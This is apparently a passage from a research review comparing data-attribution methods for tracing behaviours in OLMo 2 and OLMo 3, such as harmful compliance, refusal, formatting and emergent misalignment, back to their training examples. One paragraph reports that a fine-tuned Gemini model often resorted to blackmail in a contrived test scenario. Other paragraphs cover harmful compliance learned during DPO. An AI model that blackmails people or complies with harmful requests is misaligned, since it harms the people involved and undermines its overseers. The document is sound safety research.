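Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest probing scores cut the harmful rate to 2.86%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67%. This is good evidence that the high-scoring pairs were partly responsible for the behaviour.

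Swapping 30,000 pairs chosen with the probing vector lowered the rate by 78%, from 7.63% to 1.66%. Swapping random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, which is unsurprising because reversing about 8% of the labels weakens everything that DPO teaches. The rate after the targeted swap was about two-thirds lower than after the random one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 72.5% to 68.2% after the targeted swap and to 68.5% after the random one, so the loss came from swapping labels in general. Removing pairs didn't reduce accuracy.

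The experiment is less convincing as a comparison of ranking methods. The published confidence intervals, up to half a percentage point either way, account for the choice of test prompts but not for chance differences between training runs. The three random removals gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider spread than the gap between the probing vector and the model judge at 30,000 removals. LESS also did worse after removing 30,000 pairs than after removing 12,000, although the larger set included the smaller one. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking, but chance could also explain part of the reversal. At 3,000 removals, the model judge and LESS both did better than the probing vector.

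Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time with the probing vector, $320 with LESS and $500 with the model judge. The $30 doesn't include finding the 150 requests, which required generating and rating 3.2 million responses. The model judge rated about 757,000 responses for $500, so rating 3.2 million at the same price would cost about $2,100. LESS also needed the 150 requests, but the model judge didn't, so the judge may have been the cheapest method for someone who didn't already have them. None of these figures includes retraining.

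Xiao and Aranguri also removed every pair that contained a response from any of the four source models most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. The rankings selected different sets of four models, but removing any of these sets lowered the harmful rate to between 1.17% and 3.28%. Without a control that removes four other models, it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from removing these particular ones. The four selected with the probing vector had written the accepted responses in 26% of all pairs, so this intervention also removed far more data.

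Retraining explains where the harmful compliance came from better than it explains why formatting instructions trigger it. Many of the top-ranked prompts contained detailed instructions about tone or format, which may have taught the model to comply when a prompt contains them. But ranking pairs by both instruction-following and toxicity worked no better than ranking them by toxicity alone. A more direct test would keep the harmful pairs, delete the formatting instructions from their prompts and retrain. If the model then complied with harmful requests equally often with and without a formatting instruction, the instructions in the training data would have created the trigger.

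### Removing examples from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

Rosser and Lee tried a similar experiment in 2026 on the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of OLMo 3, with much less success. To make repeated training practical, they trained on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data, and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They started from OLMo 3 after mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and SFT that concentrates on maths, code, reasoning and following instructions.

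They chose seven behaviours that were more common after SFT: using bold and structured formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

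Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples with four kinds of method. The first, EKFAC, approximates the influence function. The second is a probe, here a logistic regression on activations, that separates responses that show the behaviour from those that don't. The third compares changes in activations, as Xiao and Aranguri do. In the fourth, a model judge reads each example. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

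For most behaviours except refusal, targeted removal did not clearly work better than random removal. The probe and the judge worked best for refusal. Removal using the probe also seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour. Without the tests of other behaviours, this failed training run would have been mistaken for a successful intervention.

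Removing 2,500 examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only 50 of the 25,000 examples (about 0.2%) combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern". However, Rosser and Lee don't report how many of those 50 were removed. The judge had instructions to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference, so it may have missed some of them. Removing all 50 with a text search would be a simpler test of whether the model learned the phrase from them.

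Rosser and Lee tested bold formatting directly by deleting the bold markup from the training data and retraining. The share of answers with bold text didn't fall. This is strong evidence that the model didn't learn to use bold only by copying it from this data, because the test didn't rely on an attribution method, which could have picked the wrong examples.

They also trained models on coding problems alone and on reasoning problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, although bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal didn't increase. Refusals returned when the coding data also included the examples most strongly linked to refusal. Removing and adding these examples therefore had opposite effects, much as removing and adding the copyright tag did in the horse photos. A control that added random examples from the full dataset would strengthen the case, because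 some of those would contain refusals too.

### A mixture with known bad data

One possible explanation is that the attribution methods don't work. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The ordinary conversations don't cause it. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, and the last row shows the result of removing exactly the bad ones:

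| Examples chosen by | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EKFAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation changes | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Known source | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked. EKFAC barely beat random removal, even though it removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did. So the result doesn't depend only on how many bad examples are removed, either because some matter more than others or because training runs differ by chance.

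But this test was much easier than the one on OLMo 3's data, because the bad examples were all about the same subject and each method could remove as many examples as there were bad ones. If the methods had removed only 10% of the mixture, even a perfect choice would have left 4,800 of the 6,000 bad examples. Random removal took out about half of the bad examples and lowered misalignment by only a quarter. The test shows that some of the methods can find a distinctive source of bad data, but not that removing 10% or 25% of a dataset is enough to reveal a cause that makes up half of it.

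### Why the results differ

The cause may have been concentrated in a few training examples for OLMo 2 and spread across many for OLMo 3. Suppose 5,000 of 25,000 training examples present both sides of an issue, and a model needs only 1,000 of them to learn the habit. Removing 2,500 of those 5,000 would have no effect, even if every one of them taught the habit, because the remaining 2,500 would be enough. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) makes this point about attribution in general. Methods that estimate the effect of removing a few examples suit behaviours that depend on those examples, but not behaviours that any large enough part of the data can produce.

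Replacing responses can reveal more than removing them. Google DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. When the responses in the training data came from a newer Gemini model, the fine-tuned model's outputs often expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and often included blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviors were much less common when the researchers used the original OLMo responses.

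They then looked for the prompts that mattered. For the doubts about the date, these were the 734 where a response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where a response involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's on just those prompts removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. As with film ratings, deleting examples leaves the other clues in place, whereas replacing the responses contradicts them. The researchers don't know whether the remaining data contained milder versions of the behaviour or taught the model a general character that included it.

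OLMo 3 may also have acquired many of the behaviours before SFT. Its mid-training data includes Tulu-3's data, which Ai2 reused for SFT. In Rosser and Lee's tests, the mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, so it was hard to tell whether it lacked a behaviour or had failed to answer. When they compared only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay", the gap between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models shrank for every behaviour and disappeared for some. A sizeable gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

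For the behaviours whose gap disappeared, SFT probably just made the model act as an assistant more consistently, and removing particular examples would not prevent that. This doesn't explain why validating feelings was so hard to remove, since another test suggested that SFT did teach it. Starting from a model without mid-training made removal somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings. But the models with lower scores for a behaviour were often worse assistants, so some of the improvement may have come from poorer training.

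The small training run is another reason for caution. Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official SFT model. A short run with few trainable parameters may mostly bring out what the model can already do, while full SFT may teach it more behavior that researchers could trace to particular examples. Xiao and Aranguri, by contrast, repeated the DPO stage on all of the data. Removal also failed for Google DeepMind with a different model, which suggests that the small LoRA run isn't the whole explanation, though Google DeepMind's training set of 10,000 examples was also small.

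The type of training probably matters as well. A preference pair contains two responses to the same prompt, and DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred response from the other. If the preferred response complies and the other refuses, the pair pushes the model towards compliance, and swapping the labels reverses the push. An SFT example makes everything about a response more likely, including its content, tone and layout. Xiao and Aranguri say they haven't tested their method on SFT.

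Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also found that preference training with DPO on two open datasets improved models' general performance but weakened their refusals of certain harmful requests. However, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT, without claiming that this holds for other models. Someone who examines only the preference data could therefore miss the cause of a safety problem.

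The two OLMo studies differ in the behaviours they tested as well as the type of training. Xiao and Aranguri used retraining to change only harmful compliance, which is closely related to refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably reduce. Refusals may be easier to trace because a response usually either refuses or doesn't, and because coding examples don't teach them. Testing bold text could help separate the two explanations, since its use increased during both OLMo 2's DPO and OLMo 3's SFT. If removing the pairs that favour bold text from OLMo 2's preference data reduced its use, the type of training would be the more likely reason for their different results.
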